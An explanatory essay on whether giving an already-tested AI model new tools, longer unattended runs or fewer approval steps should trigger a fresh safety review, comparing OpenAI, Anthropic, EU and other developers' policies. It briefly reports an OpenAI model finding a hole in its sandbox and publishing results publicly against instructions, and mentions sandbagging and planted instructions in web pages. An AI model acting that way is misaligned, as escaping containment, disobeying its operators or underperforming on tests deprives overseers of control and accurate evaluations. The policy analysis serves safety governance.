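# Should adding agentic capabilities to an AI model trigger its own safety review?

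## What an agentic release is and what a safety review covers

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and build them into products like chat assistants, coding tools and web browsers. Before they launch a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities and test the protections around it. After launch, a developer may connect a chat assistant to a web browser, let it run programs on a computer, give it access to a user's files, or let it work for longer before a person has to approve the next step. An agentic release is one that lets a model take more actions, or act for longer with less human approval, whether or not the developer has changed the model itself.

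Some of the best-known AI products became agents well after launch, including ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity, which both date from 2022. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 24 had launched or received a major agentic update in 2024 or 2025. Whether a developer's earlier safety tests still count after such an update depends on what has changed, and an agent has several parts that can change separately.

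### Weights, scaffold and affordances

An agent system consists of a model and the software around it, called the scaffold. The model's weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can rebuild everything else in the product without changing the weights. The scaffold lets the model plan, call tools, keep notes and run in a loop, where the result of each action becomes part of the next input. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

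The scaffold matters to safety because it can change what the same weights do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of a model that cannot mount cyberattacks by itself. If the developer puts the manual for some attack software into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the model may learn the skill from the manual. Testing only the weights would not reveal this.

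An affordance is something a model can access or do in a given deployment. Affordances include tools, accounts, computing power and the freedom to act without approval. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that a developer who has to grant an affordance can still narrow it by limiting permissions. For instance, an agent might be able to read a user's mail but not send any.

Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any possible affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its current position. A model without internet access may be absolutely capable of browsing the web, but it is not contextually capable of it. A model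 that can browse but cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to find an online calculator, which would make the addition a reachable capability. On this account, a new tool expands a model's contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged.

Much of the dispute over agentic releases depends on that last point. Testers work with the tools and techniques that exist on the day of the test, and it is an open question how close that brings them to measuring absolute capabilities. If they could measure those, one thorough test would cover every tool that the developer might add later.

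The vocabulary is not settled. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a proposal for governing agents, uses "capabilities" only for the actions a system can carry out by itself with its tools, such as running code or searching the internet. It classes the system's design and components, including the language model, as affordances. So a company that connects a terminal to an old model and announces "no new capabilities" could be right in Sharkey's absolute sense but wrong in the paper's. Sharkey's terms suit release decisions better because they separate what the model has learned from what a deployment lets it reach.

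### Four changes that make a product "more agentic"

A developer can add agentic capabilities by training new weights. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), for example, describes the model behind ChatGPT agent as a new agentic model. A review is fairly easy to justify in such cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on testing for severe risks, covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally. However, new weights do not always trigger the full process. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already placed below its danger thresholds, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless it has reason to think that capability has risen significantly. A little extra training in browser use could fall under this exemption.

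A developer can also keep the model's weights unchanged and add tools, such as a browser, a terminal (a program that runs typed commands) or a link to the user's documents. The model has had no new training, but it can now change files and web accounts, and it reads material that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

A product can also become more autonomous with the same tools if people supervise it less. Staufer and colleagues use a five-level scale of autonomy, from a user who directs every step to one who only observes. Products with similar tools are at quite different levels. Command-line agents typically ask before they edit a file or run a command. Several browser agents ask only at risky steps such as logins and payments, and Perplexity's browser, Comet, doesn't ask at all once a task has begun. A list of each product's tools would not show these differences, and a developer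 may need to change only a setting to move a product up the scale.

Longer runs are similar to looser approval requirements, since both reduce how often a person checks the work. There is some evidence that run length matters by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available to some of its staff. The model was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it followed the benchmark's instructions instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and published the results on a public website. Earlier models had stopped at the same barrier. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access until it had written new tests and added monitoring of whole runs. The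 episode does not isolate the effect of run length, because OpenAI had also trained this model to persist, and it does not show what an older model would do with the same amount of time.

Finally, the same product can go to more people. This doesn't change any single run, but Sharkey and colleagues count wider distribution as an affordance too, because a system with more users affects more of the world and is more likely to reach someone who wants to misuse it. The first users may be the developer's own staff. OpenAI applies its framework to significant agents that it deploys only internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards.

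Actual releases mix these changes, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributed, so a simpler, invented case is more useful here. A company trains a model, tests it and launches it as a chat assistant. Later, it gives the assistant a browser, a terminal and access to users' files, and the assistant asks for approval before taking any consequential action. Two months later, the company lets it run for hours without approval. The weights and the set of users stay the same throughout.

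The example is simpler than many real cases because a single company controls everything. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and many come from businesses that did not train the model they use. Such a business knows its own scaffold and tools but cannot inspect the model, while the model's developer may never see the finished agent.

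### What a review can contain

"Safety review" can refer to several activities. OpenAI's framework, whose text dates from April 2025, is a useful guide to them because it assigns each its own document or decision. OpenAI was still applying the framework to its newest models in August 2026, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, though it also said there that it needed a broader approach.

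The process starts with capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do to see whether it may have reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is for a model with tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI said in August 2026 that preliminary evidence suggested a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Because the definition of that threshold includes tools, testing a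 model without them could not rule out that it meets the threshold.

The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do. They may write better prompts, build scaffolds, fine-tune the model or give it more computing power. OpenAI aims to approximate what a capable attacker could extract, so it uses the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time.

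A safeguards evaluation assesses whether the protections around the deployed model work. OpenAI compiles a report that lists how severe harm could occur in that deployment, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. It is willing to consider arguments such as that a model cannot cause harm because it lacks the output channels or permissions to do so, or that people and automated monitors will catch harmful actions in time.

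If the chat assistant's developer relied on the missing output channels, its safety argument fails on the day the assistant gets a terminal, even if the capability tests were perfect. If the developer relied on a person approving each important action, the argument still holds that day but fails two months later. A capability result might carry over from one configuration to the next, but an argument about safeguards may well not, because it refers to a particular configuration.

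At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group then reads the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or recommend different conditions of deployment, which for the assistant might mean keeping the approval step. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The advisory group also decides whether the framework covers a release when that is unclear. If a model's test scores stay below the warning levels OpenAI set in advance, the group may recommend no further action, and the review can end there.

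The last part of a safety review is publication. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a release, describing its tests, results and safeguards. Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had a system card specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their survey used public information up to the end of 2025, plus corrections from the few companies that replied, so the figure measures what developers disclosed. Developers may have tested some of the other 26 agents thoroughly without publishing the results.

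Reviewing an agentic release "in its own right" could mean any of four things, and these involve quite different work in the chat assistant's case.

| What the developer does afresh | When the assistant gets its tools | When it may run for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Test whether the browser and terminal carry the model past a threshold | Repeat the tests on tasks that take hours |
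| Safeguards evaluation | Plant hostile instructions in web pages and files, and check what the terminal can reach | Check whether monitoring stops a harmful sequence of steps that nobody approves |
| Decision by named people | Record whether the earlier tests still apply, and why | Record who accepted the loss of step-by-step approval |
| System card | Publish results for the assistant with tools | Publish the new limits and the tests behind them |

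A developer can do one of these without the others. For example, it can run every test and publish nothing, or it can hold a short meeting and record a decision that the old tests suffice, without gathering new evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes an intermediate option of lighter tests when the company has reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. Two people who disagree about whether an agentic release "needs a review" may be thinking of different rows of the table.

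Reviews also differ in which harms they cover. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms, meaning those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An assistant that deletes a user's files or sends private documents to a stranger does far less harm than that, and OpenAI deals with such harms outside the framework. An assistant could therefore be below every capability threshold and still be unsafe to connect to anyone's files.

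### The question and three answers to it

A developer has tested a model and judged it safe to release, and now wants to give the same weights new tools, longer runs or fewer approval steps. Must it first test the new configuration and decide again whether it is safe to release, or may it rely on its earlier tests and decision?

One view is that developers should test a model once, with elicitation strong enough to cover any tools it may later get, and need no new review when those tools arrive. A second view is that new tools or wider access change what a model can do and how it can fail, so such changes need their own review before release. Sharkey and colleagues take a strong form of this view and recommend audits for decisions that expand a system's affordances. A third view is that developers should assess risk continuously rather than release by release, because risk also changes between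 releases. They would do this through monitoring, periodic checks and staged deployment, which means opening access in steps with the option to pause or withdraw it.

These views do not correspond neatly to companies or laws. OpenAI tests with the best available scaffolds, in line with the first view, but treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its framework also covers significant changes in an existing model's deployment conditions if they make the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Under its governance framework, the company considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists affordances among the possible triggers for lighter tests between full assessments. The views conflict when a developer has to decide on a particular release. When the assistant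 is due to start running for hours without approval, a developer who trusts the original tests would ship the change, one who holds the second view would wait for new results, and one who prefers continuous assessment might switch it on for a few users and watch what happens.

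## The view that the model is tested once, for whatever tools it may later get

A developer who adds tools without running new tests needs a reason to think the old tests covered those tools. The best reason is that a good capability evaluation tests a more dangerous system than the one the public will get.

### Why one strong test could be enough

Suppose that before a chat assistant launches, testers take a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. They give it a terminal, a browser, the best scaffold they can find and a large computing budget, and ask it to break into well-defended networks, but it fails. Some months later, the company adds a terminal and a browser to the public assistant, which still refuses harmful requests, asks for approval before consequential actions and runs on a smaller computing budget. The testers' version could do anything the public assistant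 can do and still could not break in, so testing the assistant would repeat the experiment with a weaker attacker.

Let C(s) be the level of dangerous capability that a fixed set of weights reaches with scaffold and tools s. Let T be the capability threshold, and let M be the highest level that testers observed across all the set-ups they tried. Suppose M is below T. If the product uses one of the tested set-ups, or a weaker one, then C(s) ≤ M, so the product is below the threshold too. A set-up stronger than any the testers tried also stays below the threshold if its capability exceeds M by less than the margin, T − M.

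Another argument for testing once is that attackers can add tools themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) told testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get around the model's refusals. Testers therefore had to test the model without its safety training, and to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use. Someone who has stolen the weights can give the model a terminal immediately, whether or not the developer ever sells a product with one. If the tests already assume such an attacker, the developer's own launch of such a product does little to change the risk of misuse.

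A capability finding can take tools into account in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the company's most serious rating so far. That threshold already assumes a model with tools, so connecting Astra to a terminal afterwards would not change the rating. A finding that a model is below the threshold should also hold when tools are added later, provided the testers tried the right ones.

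All this applies only to capability evaluation. However, OpenAI's framework notes that many safeguards can also serve several deployments, so most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing.

### Anthropic's 4x and six-month rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, turned this reasoning into a procedure with numbers. *Published company policies*, a list kept by the AI safety non-profit METR, shows that version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 and that Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

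Under version 2.2, the company first made a preliminary assessment of whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough.

The first was a gain of 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains. A 4x gain means that the model scores as well as the baseline would have with four times the training computation, even if the improvement came from better algorithms.

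The other condition was that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted better prompts and agent scaffolds among these methods. It measured them in calendar time because, as it acknowledged in the policy, it had no metric for their effect.

If a model met neither condition, it needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, chose to call for a comprehensive assessment.

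That assessment required Anthropic to map the most likely and most consequential ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. The company also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources had tried and failed to get useful results from the model. It had to forecast, informally, how much the scores would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month of the trigger.

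The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough from the thresholds. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If the company could not show that the model was far enough from a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold and strengthen its safeguards.

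Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A pass in January was therefore meant to allow for ordinary improvements over the following months, which made it reasonable to skip tests during those months.

### The chat assistant under Anthropic's rule

Suppose the company completes a comprehensive assessment of its model in January and launches the chat assistant in February. The assistant gets its browser, terminal and file access in April, and in June the company lets it run for hours without approval. The weights never change, so the gain in effective compute from training stays at 1x. The April and June releases come three and five months after the assessment, so both go out without a new test unless the officer asks for one. The six-month condition takes effect in July, and the new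 assessment ends in August, about two months after users got the long runs.

If the company had assessed the model three months earlier, in October, the six months would have run out in April, and a full assessment would have been due just as the tools arrived. The rule would have given a different result for the same model and tools only because the date of the last assessment was different.

The rule works better for gradual training. If the company also retrained the model several times, and each update brought a gain worth 1.6x in effective compute, the gains would multiply, because Anthropic counted from the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. The total would be about 2.6x after the second update and about 4.1x after the third, which would pass the 4x threshold and trigger the tests. A developer therefore could not avoid the tests by dividing a large improvement into small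 releases, as it could if each version were compared only with the one before.

Scaffolds had no such protection. Suppose the April tools raise the assistant's scores on hacking tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Anthropic defined effective compute as an improvement from a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining, the main phase of training, which comes before any product scaffold. It placed scaffolds under the calendar condition, where the tools count as three months of progress whether they are worth 5x or add nothing. Anthropic also did not combine the two kinds of gain, so retraining worth 2.5x and a scaffold worth 2x could together amount to 5x without meeting either condition after three months.

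A defender of the rule would answer that the January assessment had already allowed for the tools added in April. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale of dangerous capability, and the model scored 60 with the best scaffold the testers had. They forecast that better elicitation would add 15 points before the next round, for an expected score of 75, which is 25 points below the threshold. If the April tools add 10 points, the gain is within the forecast. If they add 30, the forecast was wrong, but the assistant is still below the threshold at 90. Only a gain of 40 points or more would bring the assistant to the threshold untested.

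This answer works if the forecast is roughly right, but Anthropic called its forecasts informal and said that estimating future effects was very difficult given the state of research. The forecast also had to cover only "widely accessible" enhancements, meaning those a moderately resourced group could achieve without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A developer's own agent product may well depend on both. So the margin protected against what outsiders might build around the model, but the company's engineers could build something better, and every user would have it once it launched.

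Version 2.2 also left a gap in cybersecurity. It set no threshold for cyber operations and only committed Anthropic to assess them on an ongoing basis, with tests before or after deployment. A terminal is probably more useful for hacking than for any other dangerous skill on Anthropic's list, so the rule was least useful for the risk that an agentic release was most likely to increase.

### Exemptions at OpenAI and in the EU Code

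OpenAI takes a similar view of retesting but gives no numbers. Its testers aim to match a capable attacker, so they may fine-tune the model if the company is going to release the weights. OpenAI ordinarily exempts a model below its High threshold from retesting when it fine-tunes the model, distils it (trains another model to imitate it) or quantizes it (stores its weights at lower precision). The exemption lasts only until the company has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

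But somebody has to look for an increase to find one. OpenAI's automated tests could do this with little effort, but its framework requires them only for models it covers. An exempt model could therefore remain exempt because nobody had tested it. The exemption also doesn't cover descendants of a model at High or above, so it cannot apply to versions of Astra.

The chat assistant is a different case because its weights have not changed. OpenAI's framework would cover its new tools only if they could plausibly take it to a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The company could reasonably conclude that the old report still applied if the original testers had given the model a browser and a terminal, but not if they had tested only conversation.

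These rules may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September.

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models gives developers another way to rely on an earlier assessment. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Under that chapter, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer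 must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The European Commission sets three conditions for the comparison, which the developer has to meet separately for each type of risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
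- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators. If it qualifies for every type of risk, the developer can also skip the regular six-month update of its report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model stops qualifying as safe, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped.

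For these comparisons, the chapter treats each version of a model separately, and the same model with different tools counts as a different version. So the company could try to show that the assistant with a terminal is similarly safe to the assistant without one. The benchmark condition is easy to meet if testers gave the model the same tools both times, since the weights are identical. The condition about new routes to harm is harder to meet, because a chat assistant can advise a person who is attacking a hospital's network, whereas an assistant with a terminal can carry out the attack. If the company considered only the chat assistant in January, it will struggle to argue that nothing material has changed.

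The chapter makes this less likely by regulating the first test. Developers must match the elicitation abilities of relevant attackers, as Anthropic's testers did. They must also match the model's expected use, including scaffolds and tools they have planned or are only considering. A company that already had the April tools on its product plan in January would have to test the model with equivalent ones. This requirement closes much of the gap that Anthropic left by preparing mainly for outsiders. It doesn't cover tools nobody had thought of, but the chapter separately requires developers to update their reports when additional tools materially change a model.

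### When other developers test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 developers' published policies as of December 2025. Nine had rules on when or how often to evaluate a model, but only seven committed to eliciting its full capabilities. The argument for testing once depends on that commitment, so it has little support at Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, the five developers that didn't make it.

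The triggers vary widely. The table applies six of them to the chat assistant, assuming it gets a full assessment in January, gains tools in April and starts long runs in June. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used a score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

| Developer | What leads to another test | Result for the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
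| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | A gain worth 4x effective compute, or six months of accumulated elicitation | No test until July |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | A test in April, whatever the tools add |
| Microsoft | A first check at least every six months, then deeper tests if the model shows frontier capabilities | A check by July |
| Magic | A score above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run | No test, because there is no new training run |
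| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance in a later version | Depends on whether the tools make it a later version with new capabilities |
| Amazon | A major update that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities | Probably no test, if "underlying" refers to the weights |

The time-based rules are crude, but they don't depend on anyone noticing that a scaffold has improved. Microsoft's six-month check fits agentic releases best, because its stated purpose includes measuring progress in fine-tuning and tooling. When Microsoft runs deeper tests, it connects the model to whichever tools raise its performance most. Naver tests twice as often, but METR does not list it among the developers that commit to full elicitation. A strong test of the chat assistant in July could easily reveal more than a weak one in April.

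Rules based on performance reflect the size of a change only if testers measure performance with the new tools attached. Magic's trigger has a further problem, because a model can pass a fixed score only once, so the score cannot register anything that a later scaffold adds. METR also records that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, presumes its own model is below a threshold if it does worse on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below that threshold. This saves considerable testing, but the presumption is only as reliable as the outside developer's elicitation, and G42 might later give its model better tools than that developer tried.

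### The lower-bound objection

The main objection to testing a model only once comes from OpenAI, which itself follows much of this approach. It regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It repeated the point in its May 2026 governance framework.

If the testers' best result is M, they have shown that the weights can reach at least M. To rely on that result for every later tool, the developer needs to know that no tool will take the weights past T, and the developer cannot infer that from M alone.

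M may be too low for several reasons. Testers may have overlooked an existing technique, which more time and skill would help to correct. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI responds to sandbagging by using elicitation methods that overcome it, or by replacing the measured score with a cautious upper estimate. Finally, somebody may invent a more effective scaffold after the test, which testers could not have tried however much effort they made.

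Defenders of the view have three replies. The first is that a developer does not have to prove that M is a ceiling if it leaves a safety margin, treating a model as dangerous well before M reaches T. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Less than four weeks later, with more evidence, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, so the early warning was correct. But Astra was close to the threshold, and the case does not show how large the margin should be for a model that seems well below it.

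Neither OpenAI nor the EU chapter gives a number for the margin. The European Commission does specify what the margin must take into account, including capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. It also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which suggests a practical way to set the number. A company that forecast a 15-point gain in January and measured a 30-point gain in August should leave a wider margin next time.

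The second reply is that a developer can forecast which tools its model will get. Its forecasts of what outsiders will build are bound to be rough, but it knows far more about its own products. The EU chapter requires it to describe the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The company behind the chat assistant would have known in January that it would probably add a terminal, even if it did not know how well the model would use one. Other people's scaffolds should therefore surprise the testers more often than the company's own, at least if the product team tells them what it is planning.

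The third is to test again after a while. Anthropic's six-month condition did this, and OpenAI monitors changes in elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. The EU chapter requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. One exception is for models that have not changed. The European Commission's wording covers changes in capabilities, propensities (how the model tends to behave) and affordances, while the version in OpenAI's governance framework mentions only capabilities. A company that had given its assistant a terminal could not claim the exception under the Commission's wording, because the affordances had changed. Under OpenAI's wording it might, if it believed that the terminal had added nothing to what the model could already do.

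Together these replies support a more modest view, that a capability test can cover later tools for a limited time if the developer records which tools it tried, how far the model was from each threshold and how much improvement it expected. Anthropic partly linked the distance from a threshold to the expected improvement. When a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place. The same approach would suit scaffolds. For example, a model 5 points below the threshold would need new capability tests before receiving a terminal, but a model 40 points below would not. To apply such a rule, a developer would need to estimate how many points a terminal adds. Anthropic could not measure this and used elapsed time instead.

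## The view that new tools or wider access call for a new review

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers use it. After release, the harm a model causes also depends on what it can access, who checks its work and how many people use it. Supporters of a new review argue that a developer who changes any of these should reassess the risk, even if the weights are the same and the capability test was sound.

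### Why reach matters as well as ability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chat assistant handles a million tasks a month after it gets its tools in April, and that in one task in 10,000 it attempts something damaging, such as deleting a folder the user still needs. That makes 100 attempts a month. If users stop 90 at the approval step, 10 get through. From June the assistant acts without approval, so all 100 get through. The damage is ten times as large, although the model is no more capable and would get the same score on a capability test in April and June.

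The expected harm is N × p × (1 − q) × h, where N is the number of tasks, p is the share of tasks in which the assistant attempts something damaging, q is the share of those attempts that a person or a monitor stops, and h is the average harm from an attempt that succeeds.

Training strongly affects p, but deployment determines N, q and much of h. In February h was small because the worst the assistant could do was give bad advice, which a person would have to act on. Adding the terminal in April increased h, removing the approval step in June cut q from 0.9 to zero, and each new group of users increases N.

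The safety margin in a single strong test allows for gains in capability, so it does not cover these changes, which leave capability the same. The value of p may change, because an assistant that browses will come across web pages in which strangers have planted instructions. This weakens the case for testing once, whose defenders could argue that the company can measure p in January and calculate the effect of removing the approval step. Even if p stays the same, somebody has to put June's figures into the formula and decide whether the result is acceptable, which is already a small review.

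Regulators and legislators have adopted parts of this reasoning. The European Commission's safety chapter lists access to tools, computing power, the level of human oversight and the number of users as possible sources of risk, alongside the model's capabilities. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Qualifying incidents include cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That clause covers an attack by an unattended agent but not one in which a person approves each step.

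### Reviewing every agentic release

The strong form of this view requires a review of every agentic release, however small. Sharkey and colleagues come closest to it when they recommend audits for decisions that expand a system's affordances. Their idea of reachable capabilities provides one reason for such reviews. An assistant with a browser and a terminal can download more software or sign up for a web service, so those two tools give it access to many others. The company therefore cannot judge the size of the change by counting the tools it added.

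Another reason is that developers often cannot tell whether a change is important until they have examined it. If a rule requires a review only for important changes, developers have to guess what the review would find before deciding whether to hold one. They don't have to guess if the rule requires a review for every release.

However, under the strong form of this view, it is hard to define what counts as a release. Adding a calculator gives the assistant a new tool, and raising its run limit from 30 minutes to 35 gives it more freedom. Sharkey and colleagues also count wider distribution as an affordance, so even offering the assistant to customers in one more country would require a review if a developer took the rule literally. The developer would then have to hold hundreds of reviews a year, and most of them would probably become sign-offs with little scrutiny.

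Requiring a decision on every release, and letting the amount of testing depend on the change, is a better solution than exempting changes below a certain size. Such an exemption turns the strong form into the weaker one. A named person might write one line saying that the earlier tests still apply after the calculator is added, and order new tests for the terminal. This takes little work for trivial changes and leaves a record of each decision, including decisions not to run new tests.

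OpenAI, the European Union, California and New York have all chosen the weaker form, which requires a review only after a material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier safety justification may no longer hold. They describe such a change differently, which leads to different results for the chat assistant.

### OpenAI's four examples

OpenAI sets out what its Preparedness Framework covers in section 3.2. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the corresponding risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

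- Every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally.
- Any agentic system that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents that only its own staff use.
- Any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model that makes its capabilities report or safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable". Such changes include letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features.
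- Incremental updates and distilled models whose capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount.

OpenAI's example of agentic systems seems to fit the assistant's April release best, but a system must advance the frontier to qualify. An assistant built on a model that is several months old may not meet that requirement, even if it is far more dangerous than the chat version. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether it means its own frontier or the industry's.

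The example of changed deployment conditions fits better. A terminal is surely a significant new feature, so the company would have to run its automated tests on the new configuration and submit a new report before launch, unless the January testers had already given the model a terminal.

In June the assistant gets no new tool, but its deployment conditions change. OpenAI's wording is helpful here because it calls for a new review if either the capabilities report or the safeguards report stops applying. Dropping the approval step could undermine the safeguards report even if the capabilities report remains valid.

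This works only if there is a safeguards report to undermine, and OpenAI requires one for systems that reach a capability threshold. If the assistant's model is below High in every area, the company only has to ask whether hours of unattended work could plausibly take it past a threshold. If not, the framework doesn't apply, even though the expected harm from deleted files has risen tenfold.

A model rated High in cybersecurity would get much closer attention. OpenAI would have to explain why the model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative and why malicious users cannot misuse it. If that explanation relied on both people and automated monitors to catch harmful actions, OpenAI would have to show that the monitors are good enough alone, because the June release would remove the people. OpenAI is also studying long-range autonomy, its term for the ability to carry out a long series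 of actions, such as a full cyberattack, without human direction. If a model has this ability and is rated High or Critical in any area, OpenAI plans to require a safeguards report on misalignment, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful ends.

The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but section 3.2 makes no one responsible for bringing them to the group. A product team that saw nothing doubtful about a terminal could launch it without asking. As internal checks, OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can raise a concern about a possible violation. Outsiders can see less. OpenAI has promised to publish test results and deployment decisions for major deployments, but has made no similar promise about decisions that a release needs no review.

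### The EU code's trigger points and its rule on additional tools

The EU code of practice provides for two levels of review after a model has gone on sale. Under Measure 1.2, developers who sign the code commit to running lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" throughout the model's life. They can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it runs) or affordances (such as the tools a model can use). The tests can be automated and do not have to meet the code's full standards for evaluations. If the results are worrying, the developer broadens or deepens its assessment, or carries out a full one.

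The company behind the chat assistant could choose to test the model whenever a tool lets it change something outside the conversation, and whenever the permitted time between approvals doubles. The April release would meet the first condition and the June release the second. However, the European Commission offers affordances as only one of several options for triggers. A company that used only elapsed time and training computation could also comply, and its assistant might then go through both releases without a test. The developer must still describe and justify its choice of triggers in its safety framework, which it must give to the EU's AI Office without redactions.

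A full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must do this before the model first goes on the market, and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 are met.

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its model report, which justifies its decision to accept the risks, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. One of the Commission's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, which might come from more training after the main phase, "access to additional tools" or more inference compute. Other examples include a material change in how people use the model or build it into products, a serious incident or near miss, and new evaluation methods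 that cast doubt on the old results.

The timing depends on who caused the change. If an outside event undermines the justification, the developer has a reasonable time to respond. But if the developer deliberately changes the model, such as by giving it a terminal, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. Of the four sets of rules, the EU's comes closest to requiring a new review before an agentic release.

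Whether the assistant needs a new review in April depends on what the company did in January. If the company planned the terminal and tested the model with one, it can argue that its justification still holds after the release. If it planned the terminal but did not test it, then in January it broke the code's rule on planned tools. If it first thought of the terminal in March, it has to carry out a full assessment before the launch. It can reuse any parts of the January assessment that are still appropriate, so it could concentrate on cyberattacks and loss of control.

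The June release adds no new tool, but its hours-long runs use more inference compute, a change the Commission names. The chapter also lists the level of human oversight, including the model's autonomy, among affordances and other sources of risk. So the company would find it hard to dismiss the June release as a change of settings. It could still argue that the change was not material, for instance because its automated monitors stop nearly everything users used to stop.

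The chapter applies to providers of models, and the Commission explicitly excludes AI systems from it. The exclusion does not affect the chat assistant, because one company controls both the model and the product. If another business had built the assistant on a purchased model, the model's provider would have to consider foreseeable uses of this kind, but adding the terminal would not by itself give that business any duties under the chapter.

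### How OpenAI restates the EU rule

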